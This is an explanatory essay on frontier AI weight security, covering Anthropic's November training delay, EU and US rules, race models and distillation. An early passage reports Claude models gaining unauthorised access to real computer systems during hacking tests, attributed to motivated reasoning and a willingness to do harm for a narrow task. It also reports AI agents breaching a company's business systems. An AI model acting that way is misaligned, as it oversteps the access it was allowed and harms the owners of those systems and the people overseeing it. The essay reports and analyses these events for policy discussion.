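Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty programme's rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

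The intrusion is weak evidence about the security of the weights, because a well-run company keeps them on separate systems. But an attacker could learn from stolen messages how those systems work and who has access to them. The agents came in through a supplier's product, which is the kind of weakness Anthropic hopes to reduce by writing more of its own software. Whether the intrusion influenced that project is unknown.

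On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, an insider who had passed the company's hiring checks was willing to spy on its leaders. Anthropic also had reason to take the case seriously, because since May 2025 its security standard had not covered threats from employees with access to the systems that process weights.

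Anthropic had also had containment failures over the summer. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests, after a mistake in another company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These incidents help explain why Anthropic wanted better alignment before training a stronger model, but they are weak evidence of how well it guards its weights.

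### Whether the delay was real

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the delay might be for show. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining new models and already been planning to use the time and computing power for their later stages of training. The pause would then fall in a natural gap between runs, and Anthropic would give up very little by pausing.

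This is a serious doubt, and nothing Anthropic has published rules it out. If it is right, a more immediate problem is that the weights of those new models already exist under security that Anthropic considers inadequate for the next generation. On the other hand, a delay can satisfy the principle even if Anthropic loses little by waiting. How much it loses matters for judging whether it would also wait when waiting hurt.

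Other readers gave reasons to believe Amodei. Jacob Young thought that an employee would expose Anthropic if it used a public statement like this as cover for racing ahead. This would be a good safeguard against an invented delay but a weaker one against an exaggerated delay, because start dates for large projects are often uncertain and an employee might not know whether November had ever been realistic. Another reader, Afterimage, argued that faking the pause would sacrifice trust for very little gain, unless superintelligence was only a few months away.

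Roger Dearnaley pointed to Anthropic's other sacrifices, especially moving researchers away from work on capabilities. This is the best of the replies, because even if a gap between runs meant that Anthropic lost little by delaying, reassigning more than 100 skilled employees and several of their leaders would still be a sacrifice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's overall record is mixed, since the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so really hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't.

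Heather Cam, another commenter, was suspicious because the delay would end at about the time the new US Congress took office. The date alone proves nothing, but the announcement was politically useful to Amodei, since he made it in an essay asking for legislation. It doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors either. The company's shares, which had been trading for eleven days, rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the essay, according to ABC News, though possibly for other reasons.

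Amodei disclosed in a footnote that the delay does not cover smaller-scale research and development, which he expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, as Rojas reported. The principle doesn't forbid such work, because small experimental models are less dangerous if stolen. But the research may make the delayed model more capable than it would have been in November. Effective compute grows about 1.5-fold in six weeks at the rate Anthropic once estimated for the frontier, and more than twofold if the pace has since doubled. Some of the security Anthropic adds during the delay will therefore go towards protecting a more valuable model.

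## What laws require before a model is trained

Anthropic delayed its November training run by choice. No American law in force in December 2026 makes a developer hold back training because thieves could easily steal the resulting weights. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish safety policies. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires adequate security for the most capable models. Developers that sign a voluntary EU code also promise not to continue developing a model whose risks, including the risk of theft, are unacceptable. In both the United States and the European Union, the developer largely decides how much security is enough.

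### Europe's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Developers must provide adequate cybersecurity for these models and the equipment that holds them. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives details in its safety and security chapter.

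A developer that signs the Code must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also take account of what the developer's models can do now and what they will be able to do later. The Code doesn't explicitly list state attackers, but a company whose models can break into well-defended systems would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them.

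Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has not covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process weights. The Code doesn't specify which insiders a goal must cover, so this exclusion may be allowed. But it doesn't fit the purpose of the rule on insiders well, because these employees are the best placed to steal the weights.

An appendix lists protections for unreleased weights. The table compares some of them with RAND's scale.

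| Protection in the Code | Lowest RAND level with a similar measure |
|---|---|
| A register of every device and location that holds weights | SL2 |
| Hardened software interfaces, with few people able to bypass them | SL3 |
| Confidential computing, "as appropriate" | SL4 |
| Limits on the rate of output, as one possible way to harden an interface | SL4, where RAND wants a physical cap |

Most of the list is therefore around SL2 or SL3, with some stronger measures that are partly optional. A developer may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and may introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. Introducing them in stages is compatible with the principle about training if each protection is in place before the model gains the abilities that call for it.

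### The Code's rule on continuing development

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories "will only proceed with the development" of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Theft counts as a source of these risks, so poor weight security can be enough to stop development. A developer must also act before going further if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Measure 4.2 is closer to the principle than any policy now in force at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic.

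The Code's weakness is that each developer writes its own test of acceptable risk. For the main dangers, the developer must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that its model hasn't reached. It must also describe the protections each level needs and leave a safety margin. But the Code sets no minimum for those protections, so a developer with low standards can keep training with poor security and still pass its own test.

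Regulators may also learn late how a developer secures its model. The Code requires a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market, with lighter tests during training at points the developer chooses. The developer must also report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, describing the Security Goal and how far the protections match guidance such as RAND's. In some cases the full report can arrive 15 working days later. If a developer starts training in January and releases the model in August, thieves could steal partly trained weights at any time from January onward, but the AI Office might not see the report on the model's security until August.

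One requirement gives earlier warning. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The AI Office could use this estimate to ask about security before training starts.

### Legal standing and enforcement in Europe

The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still secure its models adequately under the Act, but it hasn't made the Code's promise about continuing development.

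The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

It began using these powers quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI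 Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A recall takes a model away from customers but leaves the weights on the developer's servers. An order to correct problems would be more useful, because it could require better security. Neither is an order to stop a training run. The Commission may also have little power over a model that a company trains for its own use and never sells in Europe.

Officials also depend on companies to tell them what happens before a model is released. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

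### California, New York and Illinois

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes the three state laws, all of which Anthropic had supported, as transparency legislation. That is a fair description of how the laws treat weight security.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Covering unreleased models is valuable because most company policies are weakest before release. But the law doesn't set a level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately describing modest security and maintaining it.

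The duty to comply lets the state enforce a company's published promises, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. If a company's framework included a promise to pause training when security fell behind, breaking that promise could be illegal. The company could still remove the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

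SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model, this rule would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt or killed, when a warning would be much less useful.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is too little to persuade a company to delay a frontier training run. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold, and far less for the leading developers.

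Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could expose a company that claims protections it doesn't have, but they will do less about one that sets itself a low standard if auditors only compare its conduct with its own framework. The first audits will also come more than a year after the point when Anthropic thinks its models might automate top research teams.

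### Federal review and the White House accord

The federal government has focused on the release of models. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. By then the weights already exist. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the arrangement covers. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported, so outsiders can't tell whether it deals with theft.

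The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the president has in effect created a licensing system without authority from Congress. If so, the government may have more power over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

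- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

None of the four calls for a company to protect its weights from theft. The wording about hacking, quoted in full in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), concerns containment. That focus is understandable after a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems, but it leaves out theft, the danger an auditor could probably do most to reduce.

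The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could later cover the security of model weights. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

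### Anthropic's proposals for a federal law

Amodei's proposals have moved closer to the principle since June, though not steadily. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted the government to regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the models for four dangers, and the government could block the deployment of unsafe models. He also wanted the law to require strong standards for protecting model weights, with testers regularly trying to break in. However, the main sanction was to block deployment, not training.

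Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, was narrower on this point. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If a threat became imminent only after someone stole the weights, it would be hard for the government to meet this test in time to prevent the harm.

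The outline that Amodei published on 30 November has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. It would make the principle a legal rule by barring developers from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless they had safety and security to match. Because the rule would also hold back their American competitors, careful developers would lose much less by waiting.

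The rule's value would depend on who decides the thresholds and what counts as matching security. If Congress left both to developers, the rule would work much like Measure 4.2 in Europe. But a statute that required RAND's SL4, for example, would have stopped every frontier developer if the latest estimates of their security are right. This may be why precise numbers are politically difficult.

Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed strongly on both points. The October draft would have overridden some state laws. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

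### OpenAI's proposal and the antitrust problem

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI's intelligence. Developers would exceed these limits only with adequate safeguards and would revise them over time. The proposal resembles the if-then commitments of 2023, except that developers would make the commitments together.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric, according to Constantin. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, which would make it suitable for a limit on training.

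In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. His objection is especially strong for weight security, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity might therefore need very different protection.

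An agreement between competitors to slow AI development might also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

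In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for a shared security standard, since companies could still compete on price and quality. An agreement not to train until every company reaches SL4 is riskier because it also limits what competitors produce. A company that delays a training run on its own, as Anthropic did, has made no agreement. Companies that wait because the law requires it haven't made one either, which is a good reason to prefer legislation.

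### Cost, open weights and certification

In the same June essay, Amodei acknowledged that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that early rules could have imposed pointless costs while missing the real dangers. This objection applies less to security than to most AI safety work, because people were protecting valuable files long before language models existed. The higher security levels are still very expensive, and a binding rule would hurt small developers most, since isolating a network takes a larger share of a start-up's budget. The EU's Code allows smaller companies simpler compliance where that is proportionate, although a dangerous model stolen from a small company is as dangerous as one stolen from a large company.

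Open-weight developers pose a different problem because they intend to give their weights away. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August argues that open models encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. A law requiring strong weight security for every capable model could make it impossible to publish such a model's weights. The American testing arrangement avoids this conflict by exempting open models, according to TechCentral.ie, but the models anyone can copy then get the least scrutiny.

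The EU's approach is better. A signatory must protect weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, and it can publish them only if it finds the resulting risk acceptable. The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This exemption makes sense when the model is weaker at everything. The wording is less clear about a model that is worse overall but better at finding software flaws, and a developer shouldn't be able to use the exemption for such a model.

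Someone also has to decide whether a developer's security is good enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development. That seems right for many security measures, since an auditor can count the people with access to weights or test a cap on outgoing data by trying to send a large file past it. It is much harder to certify that a system would stop a top intelligence agency, because even RAND's experts disagreed about what that would take.

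Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would still have a reason to please the companies that choose them. A government agency would be more independent. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about state hackers, but it works largely in secret. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that the United States still has no predictable legal process for evaluating the security of frontier models. The EU's Code requires outside security reviews only where a developer's own expertise is inadequate.

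Whoever approves a run before it starts would also have to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

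## Whether holding back only hands the lead to less careful developers

A developer that waits until it can secure a model cannot count on its rivals to wait too. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for withdrawing its promise to stop training, and the same worry applies to any law that binds only one country's companies. Waiting does harm if three things are true: rivals will carry on, they are less careful, and a careful developer that leads has influence worth keeping. The dangerous model would then appear at about the same time with weaker security, and the developer most worried about it would have less influence over what happens next.

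Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's November delay, put rough numbers on the objection. If AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when the careful developer builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent when anyone else does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But a short delay would be worthwhile if it raised the careful developer's chance of success to 85 per cent and carried less than a one in five chance of the developer losing its lead.

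The premise about influence comes partly from Amodei's own account of his experience. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. This kind of influence also depends on being seen as careful, so a developer that keeps its lead by training models it can't protect makes its example less worth following.

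It is also unclear whether the nearest rivals are less careful, at least about securing weights. Outside estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same level, SL3 or slightly below. If the second developer guards its weights as well as the first, the risk of theft hardly changes when the second takes the lead. Every developer also tends to think it is more careful than its rivals, and none of them will hold back if they all act on that belief.

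### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

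Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. With μ still at 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would take full precautions.

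When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and e is enmity. At that level, the second team would have to take too much risk to overtake it. With enmity at 1, for example, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. This supports both sides of the dispute, because a developer with no lead takes no precautions, but one with a lead can use it up on safety and still finish first.

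Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI at the time, treated the race as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Every company would prefer that all were careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does. They are also more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being the only one to do so and gain little by cutting corners while others cooperate. The problem is worse between close competitors because cutting corners can then decide who leads, and American frontier developers are very close.

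They also doubted that being first is always so valuable. A company that comes later can learn from the leader's research and from how the market develops, and the race may have no fixed end. Anthropic delayed the first Claude, for example, and is now one of the leading developers. But that delay was in 2022, when AI contributed little to building its successors. If each model now speeds up work on the next, a lost lead may be much harder to recover.

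*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing developers that can each change speed at any time while safety improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk doesn't fall as the gap grows. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last. When it is high, restraint is stable but constant racing isn't. Under restraint, the leader advances a certain distance beyond safety, then stops until safety or its rival catches up. The rival keeps developing at full speed, so a leader can have selfish reasons to pause even if the firm behind it doesn't. This applies only partly to theft, because a disaster in the model hurts both firms, whereas a rival that steals the weights gains from the theft.

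Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less encouraging about acting alone. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the world gets much less of the benefit. Gan assumes the 75 per cent figure and models catastrophe from misaligned AI, not theft. Still, it is plausible that for security too, one developer's restraint helps, but far less than a rule for everyone.

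### A lead that thieves can take

The race models leave out theft, which could keep a developer that trains first from staying ahead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country is likely to gain a huge lead in AI while its competitors can steal its model weights and are skilled enough to run and improve the stolen model. They also doubt that quick fixes over a few months could bring companies up to security levels SL4 or SL5.

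People who play simulation games of the AI race seem to expect the same. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all of its games. This is weak evidence about real spies, because players bring their own expectations to a game.

The strength of this reply depends on which rival the developer fears. A hostile state may well try to steal the weights, so a developer that rushes to train a poorly protected model to stay ahead of that state may help it get the model sooner. Another American company is much less likely to steal them. If the developer fears that a careless domestic competitor will win the market and set the industry's standards, theft is largely irrelevant, and waiting does help that competitor.

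### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how the two fears conflict. A leading developer can train a dangerous model now. A second developer is 3 months behind it, and an adversary willing to steal weights is 9 months behind. The adversary has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the second developer's weights. Thefts are independent and happen as soon as the weights exist. These gaps are close to Amodei's estimates for American and Chinese developers.

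If the leader trains now, there is a 40 per cent chance that the adversary steals the model and gets the capability at once. If the theft fails, the adversary gets it either after 3 months by stealing from the second developer or after 9 months through its own work, an average of 6 months. The average delay overall is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months.

If the leader waits 1.5 months and cuts the risk to 10 per cent, the adversary's average delay becomes 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.55 months. If the leader needs 6 months to make the same cut, the second developer trains first, and the average delay is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 9) = 5.85 months. Waiting the extra four and a half months delays the adversary by only about nine more days, and the leader loses its lead.

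The table repeats the calculations for a second developer that the adversary is certain to steal from. It also gives the leader's average head start over the adversary (the adversary's date minus the leader's).

| What the leader does | Adversary's date, 50% chance of robbing the second developer | Leader's head start | Adversary's date, certain to rob the second developer | Leader's head start |
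|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains now, 40% theft risk | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months | 1.8 months |
| Waits 1.5 months, 10% theft risk | 5.55 months | 4.05 months | 2.85 months | 1.35 months |
| Waits 6 months, 10% theft risk | 5.85 months | None (0.15 months behind) | 3.0 months | None (3 months behind) |

When the second developer's weights are certain to leak, the adversary has the capability after 3 months whatever the leader does. Delaying training can gain at most 1.2 months over training now, because the second developer's lag sets the limit. This is a good argument for shared security standards, since a leader may do more to keep a capability from an adversary by helping its nearest competitor improve security than by further improving its own.

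Whether the short delay succeeds also depends on its purpose. It makes the adversary wait longer in both cases, which helps if defenders need time to fix software or prepare for new weapons. But it lengthens the leader's head start only in the 50 per cent case. If the adversary is certain to steal from the second developer, even perfect security after 1.5 months would leave a head start of 1.5 months, down from 1.8.

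The assumed cut in risk is probably too large. Frontier developers have improved their weight security by less than one RAND level in almost three years, so cutting the risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent in six weeks would be remarkable. If the leader got the risk down only to 30 per cent, the adversary would have the capability after 4.65 months. That is still later than if the leader had trained at once, but the leader's head start would fall to 3.15 months. In the 50 per cent case, a delay of 1.5 months increases the leader's head start only if the leader gets the risk below 20 per cent.

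The example also simplifies in other ways. A thief can steal the weights at any time after they exist, so the risk builds up over months. Thefts aren't independent, because developers use similar software and the same few cloud companies, and a method that works on one may work on the next. The example assumes that the adversary needs no time or chips to use a stolen model, and that nobody changes pace in response to anyone else. An average date doesn't distinguish a state that keeps the weights secret from a criminal gang that publishes them.

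### Whether other developers would follow

Rivals' behaviour matters so much that the best argument for one developer waiting alone may be that it changes what they do. Williams and Freund thought that if Anthropic had actually paused, it would have credibly signalled that it took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective problem.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument about countries. Their opponents see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoffs from racing to reflect the dangers and the difficulty of keeping a lead. With these lower payoffs, if the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

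On these payoffs alone, racing is still never worse than holding back. The argument for restraint therefore depends on it making the rival less likely to race, which they think it would. If the rival is certain to race when you do, holding back is the better choice as long as it gives the rival more than a one in three chance of holding back too. They warn against placing much weight on the exact numbers, but the calculation shows that the two sides disagree about how likely a rival is to respond to restraint by holding back.

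Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Their preregistered predictions failed, as neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference. In further analysis, they found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

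The experimenters found these patterns only after their main predictions failed, and they studied people playing for small stakes, not companies. If the patterns do hold for companies, they support both sides of the argument. A leader that holds back may encourage its rivals to be careful, but a careful developer that falls behind may become less careful itself.

Developers can respond only to what they can see their rivals doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other gives in. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

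Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. In their model, with two teams and both μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when capabilities become public. The teams choose once and can't retaliate, so they can use the information only to work out how little safety they can get away with. This may be avoidable with weight security, because an outside evaluator could confirm that a run hasn't started and that the promised protections are in place without telling competitors what the developer's models can do.

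It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's delay will lead other developers to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for the slowdown Amodei proposed in September, but supporting a joint slowdown requires little sacrifice from a company. Amodei argued then that coordination would gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, which is much easier to ask for than unilateral restraint. No other frontier developer is publicly known to have postponed a training run to protect the weights.

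Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. If the delay contributed to the rise, competitors have less reason to fear how investors would react to a delay of their own.

### Copying through outputs and open weights

An adversary may not need to steal weights. It can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, or use a model whose developer has published the weights. If either method gives it nearly the same abilities within months, a developer that delays training to prevent theft may be giving up a lot for very little benefit.

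According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI described such copying as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and said it made their development significantly faster and cheaper. The companies drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, so if a single developer blocked them, they would just turn to its competitors.

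Distillation is hard to block. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks may be simple to stop, but that it is much harder to prevent companies from buying up other people's conversations with a model.

The best current figure for the gap is Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The estimate comes from a competitor and covers Chinese models in general, but it is a rough guide to open-weight models because Chinese developers have published the weights of many of theirs. If it is right, preventing a theft keeps a capability from an adversary for about a year at most.

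In the worked example, the adversary's lag of 9 months already sets such a limit. Suppose distillation shortened the lag to 5 months. The adversary would then have the capability after 2.4 months if the leader trained at once, or after 3.75 months if the leader waited 1.5 months and cut the risk to 10 per cent. Waiting would still set the adversary back by 1.35 months, compared with 1.95 months under the 9-month lag. But the leader's head start, which waiting increased under the 9-month lag, would now fall slightly, from 2.4 months to 2.25.

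Distillation is an incomplete substitute for theft because it requires access to a model's answers. A developer can keep the public from using an unreleased model, but attackers can steal its weights even early in training. A copy trained on a model's answers is also usually weaker than the original. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that DeepSeek's R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it was partly distilled from one of them. He hadn't seen anyone prove that it was. He expects some attackers to want the actual weights regardless.

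As Thiergart argued in 2025, security would still matter if China caught up, because it protects against sabotage. Once AI does much of the research, two evenly matched countries have strong reasons to damage each other's models, and the victim might never recover. That is a reason to build good security, but it doesn't by itself justify delaying a training run. The case for delay is strongest for models well ahead of anything an adversary could distil or download, and fairly weak for models that are only as capable as those.

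### If the necessary security does not exist

SL5 may not be achievable for years, so a developer that waits until it can secure a model requiring SL5 could wait indefinitely. A rival three months behind would catch up in that time.

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that developers can't protect AI from sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research too much to be worth it. Writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he took their reasons seriously. Attackers need to succeed only once. Developers depend on hardware and software from many suppliers, and on many foreign staff who could not get a security clearance. A measure that cut a company's speed in half, or drove its researchers to a competitor, would be untenable.

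Brundage nevertheless thinks that weight security is achievable for the models where it matters most, because weights are very large and few people need direct access to them. Customers and most researchers only need a model's answers. A data centre could release those through a few closely monitored channels, restrict everything else, and require several people to approve any transfer of weights. He compares this to protecting the private keys that underpin secure websites, which billions of people rely on every day and which their owners routinely keep safe, even though they would be worth billions to a thief. He is much less hopeful about algorithmic secrets, which someone can memorise and pass on in a sentence or two.

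The comparison with private keys is imperfect, since a key is a tiny file that can be stored in a special-purpose device, while a frontier model has to run on thousands of chips. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, which many experts count on to protect weights in use, did not yet work at that scale. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for it, and companies to publish what they learn, so that no developer bears the whole cost alone. This also partly answers the worry about falling behind, because a company loses less by adopting security that its competitors can adopt just as cheaply.

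His aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. This is a more practical test than stopping every conceivable attack, and a developer could meet it without reaching SL5. But a state that is a year behind might still pay far more than the price of training a model in order to have it today.

Most models don't need SL5, so the principle need not halt their training indefinitely. It might do so for a model that could automate AI research. Thiergart thought developers were about three years late in preparing for SL5, and she listed as an open question whether they could run models for customers under it at all. A single developer that stopped until it had the answer would almost certainly lose its lead, and it would achieve little unless its nearest rivals stopped too. For such models, the objection is right about a developer acting alone, and only a law or an agreement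 could make the principle work.

### Using better models to build the security

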